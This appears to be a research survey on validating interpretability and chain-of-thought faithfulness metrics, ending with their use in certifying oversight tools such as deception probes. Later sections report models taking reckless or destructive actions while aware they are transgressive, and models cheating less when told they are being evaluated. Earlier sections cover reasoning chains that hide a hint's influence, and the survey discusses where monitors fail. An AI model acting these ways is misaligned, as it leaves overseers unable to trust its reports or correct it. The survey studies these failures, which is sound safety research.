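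Probes that detect constructed examples of unfaithfulness may miss the ones experts find. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify a supplied answer, then trained probes to tell these chains from genuine solutions. The probes succeeded on all seven models, but in the two with human labels for comparison, they showed no significant ability to identify the chains that the experts had called unfaithful. Probes trained on the hint chains carried over in some cases, though which training questions worked depended on the model. The cleanest examples of unfaithfulness were the easiest to detect and the least like those the experts had found.

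### Consistency and models with edited beliefs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that chain-of-thought faithfulness tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could pass by giving the same false account of its reasoning every time.

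CC-SHAP, an alternative measure, also takes the input into account. It uses SHAP, the credit-dividing method used for attribution maps, to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation. The score measures how closely the two patterns match, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a verdict on a film review depended mainly on "superb" while the explanation depended mainly on the lead actor's name, the score would be low. In one set of CoT results, the averages ranged only from −0.11 to 0.18.

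Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a more detailed measure of self-consistency. Self-consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because an explanation can draw on the right words and still be false about what the model did with them. CC-SHAP scores also depend, as SHAP values do, on how one removes words from the input.

To test metrics against a known answer, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, changed what models believe:

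1. Start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make one copy of the model believe that she is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should now answer "no", for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each belief.
4. Give both explanations to the metric, using the copy that believes she is a researcher. The explanation that calls her a researcher should get the higher score.

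A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, counting a tie as half, so random scoring gives 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics this way, including CC-SHAP and the four based on altered chains, on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions.

Filler Tokens did best overall, though the best metric varied by task and model. Scores that measure how far the answer's probability moves generally did better than yes-or-no versions, though they could be sensitive to noise. Ties partly explain the difference. A yes-or-no metric that scores both explanations the same in 80% of pairs and ranks the other 20% perfectly has a diagnosticity of only 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary of these results, prominent metrics often failed to beat a random baseline.

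Zaman and Srivastava mainly changed a model's beliefs by putting a new fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to bring out the difference. Their answer key is better than a reader's impression, but it assumes that the model answers "no" because of the new fact. The model might instead answer "no" because the prompt seems to be about someone else.

Removing the whole chain did best here, whereas removing single steps ranked chains backwards on the human labels. These results come from different metrics and different kinds of comparison. Zaman and Srivastava compare two explanations of the same answer from the same model, so the difficulty of the question can't favour either. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, a faithful chain may come from an easy question and an unfaithful one from a hard question, and that difference affects the metric. A score could therefore be useful for choosing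 between two explanations of one answer but useless for finding the least trustworthy chains in a large collection.

### Counting whether the model admits to a hint

A different kind of test looks for something the model left out. Anthropic describes a version for reasoning models, based on earlier work by Turpin and colleagues. The tester adds a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the chain admits this:

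faithfulness = (switched answers whose chains acknowledge the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

Someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 chains in which twelve models had switched to a hinted answer and classified them in three ways:

- A set of 38 text patterns, which catch phrases such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4%.
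- The same patterns, followed by a vote among three language models on any chain the patterns missed, found them in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7%.

The vote could only add to what the patterns had found, so the combined figure had to be at least as high as the figure from the patterns alone. Claude Sonnet 4 applied a different criterion, whether the chain presented the hint as a reason for its answer. A chain that begins "The professor suggested C, but let me check" and then argues for C on other grounds mentions the hint but doesn't present it as a reason.

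The gap depended heavily on the kind of hint. Sycophancy hints, such as the professor's opinion, produced the largest. (Young's breakdown by hint for the patterns alone averages to about 82%, which doesn't match the overall 74.4%, so the table omits it.)

| Hint | Chains | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
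| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For sycophancy hints, the patterns and vote agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 on 56.5% of chains. Given how often each method labels a chain faithful, they would agree on 53.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or 0.06. Only the patterns and vote found an acknowledgement in 883 of the 885 disagreements, and only Claude Sonnet 4 did in the other 2.

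The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the twelve models. Qwen3.5-27B came first by patterns and vote, with 98.9%, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8%. An earlier study had reported 39% for it, but with different prompts, a different version of the model and another classifier. Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct. A published rate means little without the exact definition of an acknowledgement, and rates from studies with different definitions can't be used to compare models.

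This affects other metrics when researchers judge them against hint acknowledgement. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) did so in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, using two models that had switched to hinted answers. As judged by four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Jia and colleagues then checked which of their automatic metrics also ranked Qwen higher.

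One metric that failed was meant to measure whether the model needs its chain. It compares the model's probabilities for each answer, p, with and without access to the chain:

necessity = KL( p(answer | prompt and chain) ‖ p(answer | prompt) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing the chain changed Qwen's probabilities less, so Qwen scored lower on this metric despite supposedly being the more faithful model. Qwen scored higher on gradient-based metrics, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the chain.

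With only two models to rank, a random metric would order them correctly half the time, so the gradient metrics' success is weak evidence that they are valid. The necessity score's failure is also hard to interpret, because the score and the judges may be measuring different things.

Jia and colleagues found a clearer fault in a related score, which compares the answer's probabilities with and without direct access to the prompt. In a model trained to repair computer code, the score varied strongly with how certain the model was of its answer, with no obvious connection to the model's use of shortcuts. They recommend the gradient metrics as the main measure but would keep the KL scores for models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

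### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava dispute the validity of the hint test. They argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced a model's answer, so a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. A chain can also mention a hint that made no difference. In their view, the test measures whether a chain mentions a known influence, which is useful to know but isn't the same as faithfulness.

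They first reproduced the usual result, finding that in three small models at least 80% of chains that had followed a hint failed to mention it. They then scored those chains in two other ways. Filler Tokens counts a chain as faithful if replacing it with dots changes the answer. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The other method trains the model to forget one step at a time, and counts the whole chain as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without CoT. For one Llama model, at least half the chains this method could test passed for every kind of hint.

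These results show that the metrics disagree, but not which one is wrong. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that there is "currently no gold metric" for faithfulness, only proxies. Long chains also pass the forgetting test more easily. If the disruption from retraining had a 20% chance of changing the answer at each step, regardless of the step's content, a five-step chain would pass 67% of the time.

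Zaman and Srivastava's next argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They sampled up to 128 chains per question and kept the n that followed the hint. If c of those mention it, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With a hint from a professor, one model's score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, though the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or took the form of black squares marking an answer, extra attempts made little difference.

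Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that the chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But faithful@k can't fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If a model mentions the hint at random in one chain out of ten, it has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen chains. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance is less than 2%, so the curve looks flat. Different base rates could therefore produce both kinds of curve. Also, a person who reads only one of the sixteen chains won't see a mention that appears in another.

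Their strongest evidence separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the plain question, x′ the question with the hint, and c and c′ the chains that the model writes for each. Then, averaging over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it sees no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original chain of thought raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If leaving out the hint but using the chain written with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. The hint then works mainly by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought.

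With the professor's hint, chains that didn't mention the hint still had an indirect effect clearly above zero for all three models on all three tests. These chains carried some of the hint's influence to the answer, so they were not just added after the decision. Results for larger models were more mixed. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, the indirect effect was negative, so the chains pushed the model away from the hinted answer.

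A chain with a positive indirect effect can still mislead readers about why the model gave its answer. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, which then causes it to answer C. The chain affects the answer, and every sentence in it may be true. But a reader will conclude that the model chose C on the merits, when without the hint it would have argued for a different answer.

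Zaman and Srivastava's measurements also depend on a language model that judged whether each chain mentioned the hint. The judge agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, and a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison with the other two metrics using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions didn't change. That check supports the finding that the metrics disagree, but it doesn't correct the faithful@k curves, which rely on the judge to count mentions.

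## What the failures have in common and which tests exposed them

The table compares twelve of the metrics from the earlier sections. The years run from a metric's proposal to the first study that clearly exposed the problem, so they involve some judgement.

| Metric | Stated target | What moved the score | Test that showed it | Years to exposure | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether an attribution map marks the right place | Objects near the centre of photographs | Always pointing at the centre | 0 (2016) | Harder photographs help, but the score still assumes that networks look where people do |
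| Deletion | Faithfulness of a map | Reaction to unnatural images | Retraining on images with pixels removed | 3 (2015–2018) | Partial: leave patches out, or train on gaps |
| Weight randomisation | Whether a map depends on what the network learned | Noisy maps, and images with only one object | Tasks with competing objects | 3 (2018–2021) | Usable as pass or fail, not for ranking |
| ROAR (retraining after removal) | Faithfulness of an attribution method | Shape and smoothness of the removed region | A classifier trained on the shapes alone | 4 (2018–2022) | Partial: better filling hides the shape, but smoothness still counts |
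| Probe accuracy | What a network has learned | Memorised words, and information in the input | Random labels and random networks | No single proposal | Compare with random networks, then intervene |
| Simulation score | Accuracy of a neuron's description | Easy comparison texts | New sentences chosen to break the description | 0 (2023) | Better metrics exist but need many more texts |
| Autointerp score | Whether sparse autoencoder latents are meaningful | Latents that fire on single words | Autoencoders trained on random networks | 1 (2024–2025) | Report the random network's score too |
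| Circuit faithfulness | How much of a behaviour a circuit explains | Type of ablation and averaging | One circuit under many versions of the test | 1 (2023–2024) | No agreed standard |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Whether a network runs an algorithm | Flexibility of the alignment map | Random networks | 3 (2022–2025) | Open |
| Same answer with and without reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning | Accuracy | Models of very different ability | 1 (2023–2024) | The corrected score also follows accuracy |
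| Step removal | Faithfulness of a chain of thought | Ability to fill in a missing step | Human labels, split by correctness | 1 (2025–2026) | None |
| Hint acknowledgement | Whether a model admits an influence | Definition of an acknowledgement | Three classifiers on the same chains | 3 (2023–2026) | State the definition |

Six of the eleven dated problems were found within a year. This doesn't show how long a faulty metric usually goes undetected, because the table can include only faults that someone has found, and any fault found in a metric from 2025 must have been found quickly. Most of the repairs narrow the conclusion a researcher can draw without making the original conclusion true.

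### Six causes

Six causes account for these cases, and some metrics suffer from several.

- **Unnatural interventions.** The experimenter puts the network in a state it never met in training, and the score records its reaction. Grey squares do this to image classifiers.
- **A measuring tool with too much capacity.** A large probe or a flexible alignment map can work out the answer by itself. ROAR's retrained classifier did so when it read the class from the shape of a hole.
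- **Information already in the input.** Random layers pass on much of what the words contain, so a probe can find sentiment in a network that has learned nothing.
- **A correlated third variable.** Models that know the answer depend less on their written reasoning, so scores for dependence follow accuracy.
- **Human expectation.** People reward explanations that match their own. *Unifying VXAI* sets out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation, and judging by looks leads to the right conclusion in only one of them.
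- **Unreported choices and noise.** Two researchers can score the same circuit differently because they ablate it differently, or score the same latent differently because they drew different texts.

### Four statistical failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies failures by what goes wrong between the measurements and the explanation. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. A researcher has to choose which questions the stand-in must answer, what kinds of stand-in to allow, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its risk, or average error:

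risk(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), over the chosen questions q

For a circuit, the questions might ask what the network outputs after certain ablations, and D would measure the difference between two outputs. Four things can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the random seed or the sample, or the researcher ran many comparisons without correcting for them.
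- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high risk.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk.
- **Mismatch between quantity and claim:** the researcher measures one thing accurately and draws a conclusion about another, for example by treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes the property.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the experimenter sets every unit outside it to 0.

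1. The circuit containing only A outputs X, exactly as the full network does. So does the circuit containing only B, and so does the one containing both. All three have a risk of zero.
2. More data can't separate them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and it also rules out the circuit that contains both.
3. Now add a new kind of question. Set X to 0 but force A to 1. The network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0, because it leaves A out.
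4. Forcing B to 1 eliminates the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units answers every question correctly.

The remedy here was to test more interventions, which worked because the experimenter knew which ones would separate the two pathways. Finding such interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem. Probes and sparse autoencoders pose a different problem because many different models fit the same data. The usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting the size of the probe.

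### Where the two groupings differ

Random noise is estimation error, and a tool with too much capacity often leads to non-identifiability, since a flexible map can fit many algorithms to one network. But mismatch covers unnatural interventions, information in the input, third variables and human expectation, so classifying a failure as mismatch is a poor guide to what to do next. A deletion score needs a more natural way to remove pixels, whereas an autointerp score needs a random network for comparison.

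The four modes also include problems missing from the list of causes. The ablation scores for the two-unit network involve no noise, no human judgement and no fitted tool, yet three circuits tie for first place. In misspecification, every available explanation is poor and a sound metric should give them all poor scores, so the fault isn't in the metric.

Unreported choices contribute to two failure modes. Different random seeds produce estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with values from another prompt measure different properties of the circuit, so the scores would still differ with unlimited data.

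### Null baselines

A null baseline is a system that lacks the property of interest but is measured the same way. Null baselines, including the fixed centre point and the random labels, exposed four of the twelve problems in the table.

The formal test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied to probes on BERT works for any score. Suppose a circuit-finding method produces a circuit that scores 0.80. The experimenter reruns the entire method, including the circuit search, on 20 copies of the network with random weights. If one copy reaches 0.80, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.095. If none does, it is 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value 20 copies can give. A network that differed from the random copies only by chance would get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

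Researchers can use baselines other than a fully randomised network to answer different questions. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the layers above them shows what the trained layers add. Randomising one block shows whether the result depends on that block, and testing a partly trained copy shows whether the result appeared earlier in training. Some of these tests take no more computation than running the network once.

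Some of these artefacts can remain even when the baseline has fully random weights, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says none can. One false result in twenty still passes at the usual threshold, and testing twelve layers gives more chances to find one. The paper also calls beating the baseline "a low bar", which is more important, because any score that tracks a model's general ability will separate trained networks from random ones, whether or not it measures faithfulness.

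A failed test weakens the evidence without proving that the network learned nothing, as with BERT and sentiment.

### Deliberately bad explanations

Another approach keeps the network unchanged and corrupts the explanation. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) introduced diagnosticity, the chance that a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Zaman and Srivastava later adapted it to chains of thought.

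Suppose a tester has ten such pairs.

- A graded metric ranks 7 pairs correctly and 3 wrongly, so its diagnosticity is 7/10, or 0.7.
- A yes-or-no metric ranks 2 pairs correctly and gives both explanations the same score in the other 8. Its diagnosticity is 0.2 if ties count against it and 0.6 if each counts as half.

Ten pairs are far too few, because tossing a coin would rank at least 7 of them correctly about 17% of the time. Chan and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. Each pair contained an explanation from an established attribution method, such as LIME, and a less faithful one that gave every word in the text a random importance.

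With BERT, comprehensiveness averaged 76.7% and sufficiency 73.6%. A metric based on whether deleting the most important word changes the model's prediction averaged only 8.1%. Deleting one word rarely changes the prediction, so most pairs tied, and ties counted against the metric.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency based on these results. But Hase and colleagues had shown that both scores are vulnerable to distribution shift, and the test doesn't rule out this problem. Some of the attribution methods also rate a word by deleting it and measuring the change in the model's confidence, which is nearly how comprehensiveness works. Explanations from these methods may have beaten the random ones partly because of this similarity.

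The estimate also assumes that the established methods are nearly always more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with probability above 1 − ε for every pair, the estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity. But nobody knows ε, and several of these methods have done badly in other tests.

To produce bad explanations, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, withheld information from the model that wrote them, because random words don't work when an explanation is a sentence. A classifier judged whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. The explanation model normally received the picture, the sentence and the classifier's answer. In one test it received only the answer, so its explanations could not draw on the picture or the sentence.

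One existing metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability, measures how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer, with a correction for explanations that give the answer away. It scored these uninformed explanations higher than the normal ones (0.068 versus 0.047), so the correction evidently wasn't enough. Two other metrics, including one that Sia and colleagues designed, ranked the normal explanations higher.

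A metric that rewards an explanation written without seeing the picture is seriously flawed. Passing this test proves much less, because these explanations are so bad. Sia and colleagues acknowledge that the normal explanations may not be faithful either, since a separate model wrote them without access to the classifier's workings. A metric could prefer them merely because they describe the picture.

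### Cases with a known answer

When testers know the right answer, they can compare two reasonable explanations instead of a reasonable one and an absurd one. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have taken. This let them label chains of thought without relying on a reader's impression. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains from ten models on thirteen tasks.

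Most of the metrics tested did little better than guessing, and they did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, and a different metric was best for single steps, at 0.59. Neither metric's performance carried over to other settings. These results are stronger evidence than a disagreement between metrics because they show that most of the metrics are wrong, not just different from one another.

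Even so, the labels depend on a definition. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* describes the part of BonaFide that uses misleading hints.

In this 2026 paper's version, every chain ends in the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and a chain counts as faithful only if it acknowledges relying on the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's objection therefore applies, since a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that a chain is unfaithful. The labels are also imbalanced, with 889 of 1,016 chains counted as unfaithful, so a detector that always outputs "unfaithful" would be right 87.5% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

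The answer key used to test a metric can also be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava tested metrics on models whose beliefs they had changed, and checked whether each change had worked. A model that has accepted a new belief should find the matching explanation less surprising than the alternative. The models nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies about capital cities, perhaps because they knew the real capitals too well. On those analogies, CC-SHAP's diagnosticity was 0.94 with one model and 0.32 with the other, but we can't learn much about the metric from either figure because the answer key is so doubtful.

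Constructed cases may also differ from the ones that matter, as they did for the probes that Angdembay and colleagues trained on justifications of supplied answers. If a metric fails on a simple case with a sound answer key, there is good reason to doubt it, but success shows only that it works on cases of that kind.

### Repeated measurement and MetaQuantus

Repeating a measurement needs no answer key. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that without true explanations nobody can establish a metric's validity, but anyone can study its reliability. Their tool, MetaQuantus, tests metrics for attribution maps by disturbing either the image or the network's weights:

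1. Make a small change that leaves the predicted class the same. The metric's scores should stay about the same, and so should its ranking of attribution methods.
2. Make a large change that alters the predicted class. The scores should now differ, and they should be worse.
3. Express each of these four results as a number from 0 to 1, and average them.

MetaQuantus compares scores before and after a change using the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is low when the scores have shifted consistently in one direction. It uses the p-value for small changes and 1 minus the p-value for large ones. The results below all use photographs and the same type of disturbance. Pixel-flipping is an early form of the deletion score.

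| What should happen | Pixel-flipping | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay the same after a small change | 0.515 | 0.868 |
| Ranking stays the same after a small change | 0.719 | 0.935 |
| Scores differ after a large change | 1.000 | 0.102 |
| Scores are worse after a large change | 0.863 | 0.026 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.483 |

The pointing game's scores are very stable, but they barely change even when the network's prediction does. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when an object fills much of the picture, almost any map will hit it. Ties make the result look worse, because a map that hits the object both before and after the change counts as no decline.

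If a small change adds only random noise to the scores, the p-values will spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Pixel-flipping's 0.515 is therefore about what a sound but slightly noisy metric would get, and the realistic maximum for the overall average is closer to 0.875 than to 1.

One faithfulness metric, which correlates a map's values with the effects of removing pixels, did much worse. After small changes, only 33 to 34% of the attribution methods kept their rank. The test ranked three methods, and randomly shuffling three items leaves an average of one in its original place, so the metric's rankings were no more stable than random ones.

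Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric needn't be valid. As an extreme case, suppose a "metric" is just the classifier's confidence in its original answer, computed without the explanation. Small changes would hardly affect it, and large changes would lower it sharply. Its ranking of attribution methods would never change, because they would all tie. It would do well on MetaQuantus without measuring anything about the explanation.

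### Splitting results by a suspected confounder

Repeating a measurement can't reveal a confound that stays the same each time, such as accuracy. Testers have to split the results by the suspected confound and score each group separately, as Angdembay and colleagues did with right and wrong answers. If a metric works on all the results together but not within each group, it was probably detecting the difference between the groups.

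Splitting the data removes only the confound that the tester thought of. One metric that Angdembay and colleagues tested counts the steps in a chain that don't follow from the question and the earlier steps. Among correct answers, it seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.62. But longer chains have more steps of every kind, and splitting by correctness hadn't controlled for length. When the researchers used the share of unsupported steps instead of the number, the AUROC fell to chance.

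The groups being compared must also be labeled correctly. When Angdembay and colleagues did their analysis, the codes for right and wrong answers were swapped in the FaithCoT-Bench documentation, so anyone who relied on it would have reported each group's results under the other's name. Angdembay and colleagues found the error by comparing the codes with the answers stored in the data, and the documentation was corrected in July 2026.

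### Agreement between metrics

Comparing metrics with one another is easy, but the results are hard to interpret. For example, Chan and colleagues ranked four explanations of a classifier's verdict on a review that calls a film "a cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation came last on sufficiency but first on a metric based on how many words one must delete to change the verdict. At least one of these rankings is a poor guide to faithfulness in the sense the user needs, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

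Agreement between two metrics can be more misleading, because they may share a fault. Suppose 20% of the variation in each metric's scores comes from faithfulness, 60% from how easily each image confuses the classifier, and 20% from independent noise. The metrics will correlate at 0.80, which looks like strong support for both, although three quarters of that agreement comes from how easily the images confuse the classifier.

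One way to look for such a fault is to score random maps with both metrics. Random maps contain no information about the network, so if the two sets of scores still correlate across images, something other than faithfulness is making them agree.

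## How to validate a metric before it certifies an oversight tool

Certifying an oversight tool means ruling out many possible faults. AI companies already use interpretability results when they assess whether a model is safe.

### Interpretability results in current safety claims

Anthropic's documents from 2026 contain several examples. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports on the model's abilities and risks. The alignment assessment in that card, which looks for harmful goals and habits, included experiments with activation oracles, SAE latents and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a network influence one another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists the alignment assessment among the claims in its argument about sabotage.

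In April Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b* of an outside summary of the card describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and flagged some of them using SAE latents for concepts such as deception and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, explains that the SAE read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and that Anthropic used gradients to find the causally important latents.

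By June, Anthropic was using interpretability to make claims about what a model knows. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analyses indicated that "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Behaviour alone can't easily establish that awareness, so the claim depends heavily on whether researchers are interpreting the internal readings correctly.

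Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, for test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's card for the model gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes its behaviour.

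The 43% is also hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge flags a share d of the transcripts in which awareness really did shape a choice, and a share f of the rest. Then

true share = (0.43 − f) / (d − f)

If d is 0.80, the true share is 47% when f is 0.10 but only 26% when f is 0.30. Published error rates like these are much harder to find than published scores.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside test of whether models behave differently when told they are being evaluated. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the work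 very tentative.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised this rating from "very low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change was based on the models' behaviour rather than an interpretability score.

### A procedure in eight steps

The failures of earlier metrics suggest an order for validating a new one:

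1. State the construct, and the decision that the score will inform.
2. List the other things that could produce a high score.
3. For each of them, choose a null baseline and a test with a known answer.
4. Repeat the measurement to see how much the score varies by chance.
5. Fix the pass mark before seeing the results.
6. Test the tool on the model and the kind of input it will meet in use.
7. Have outsiders repeat the tests.
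8. Decide in advance what would end the certification.

The checks that take little effort come early, so that a bad metric can fail before anyone runs the more demanding ones. Measuring noise comes before setting the pass mark because a sensible pass mark depends on how much the score varies by chance.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, for example, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of a deception probe so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The probe then caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They call such probes promising but consider current performance insufficient as a robust defence.

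### What the probe is for

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Honest mistakes and other false statements that the model makes without trying to mislead anyone don't count.

When validating a metric, the decision it will inform matters as much as its definition. A probe that only selects transcripts for people to read can be useful even if it misses many cases, provided it finds some that people would have overlooked. If a company treats the lack of a flag as a reason to release a model, every miss counts against the probe. An AUROC that is good enough for the first use could be far too low for the second.

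The network may also have no single feature of deception for the probe to detect. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe will work on new cases only if something consistent happens inside the network whenever it deceives. They give the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature for "discovered attack", because each one emerges from its search for good moves.

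### Other reasons for a high score

The table lists some rival explanations for a deception probe's success, with a way to check each.

| What the probe may be detecting | Null baseline | Test with a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in the text | A classifier that reads only the text, and the same probe on a network with random weights | The same sentence, true in one scenario and a lie in another |
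| Memorised examples | The same probe trained on random labels | Scenarios absent from training |
| Wrong answers | A score based only on whether the answer is wrong | Honest mistakes |
| Role play | A probe trained to recognise fiction | Truthful and lying characters in the same story |
| An instruction to lie | A probe trained to recognise the instruction | Cases in which the model ignores it and tells the truth |

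The text-only classifier is the baseline to run first because it takes little effort, and a probe that can't beat it adds nothing on those cases. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and a language model given only the transcripts has 0.98, the probe may still be detecting something real inside the network, but these results give no reason to use it as a monitor.

### Why labelled deception is hard to get

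All the tests with known answers require examples that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples and identify three obstacles.

One obstacle is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining suggests a habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything, only carrying out a trained response. To tell a reflex from an attempt to deceive, a researcher has to vary what the model thinks its audience believes and see whether its behaviour changes.

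Role play can also make a label wrong. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that the documents were secure. MASK would label this dishonest, but Gemini may have treated the exchange as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models about such prompts, all except Gemma judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users.

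The remaining obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the identity. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked with MASK prompts. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest error, and a good deception probe should not flag it.

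They also consider five ways around these problems, all of them useful and none sufficient:

- **Detecting known falsehoods** avoids questions about intent, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes.
- **Taking labels from the chain of thought** works when a model writes down its plan to deceive. It labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't separate a deception detector from a detector of talk about deception.
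- **Training a false belief into a model** gives a known answer only if the training worked, which the researcher has to check by the usual uncertain methods.
- **Studying agents at work** provides actions as well as words, and actions are better evidence of belief. But there are also more innocent explanations for what an agent does.
- **Hoping that detectors generalise** from simple cases may turn out to be justified, but nobody can confirm it without the difficult cases.

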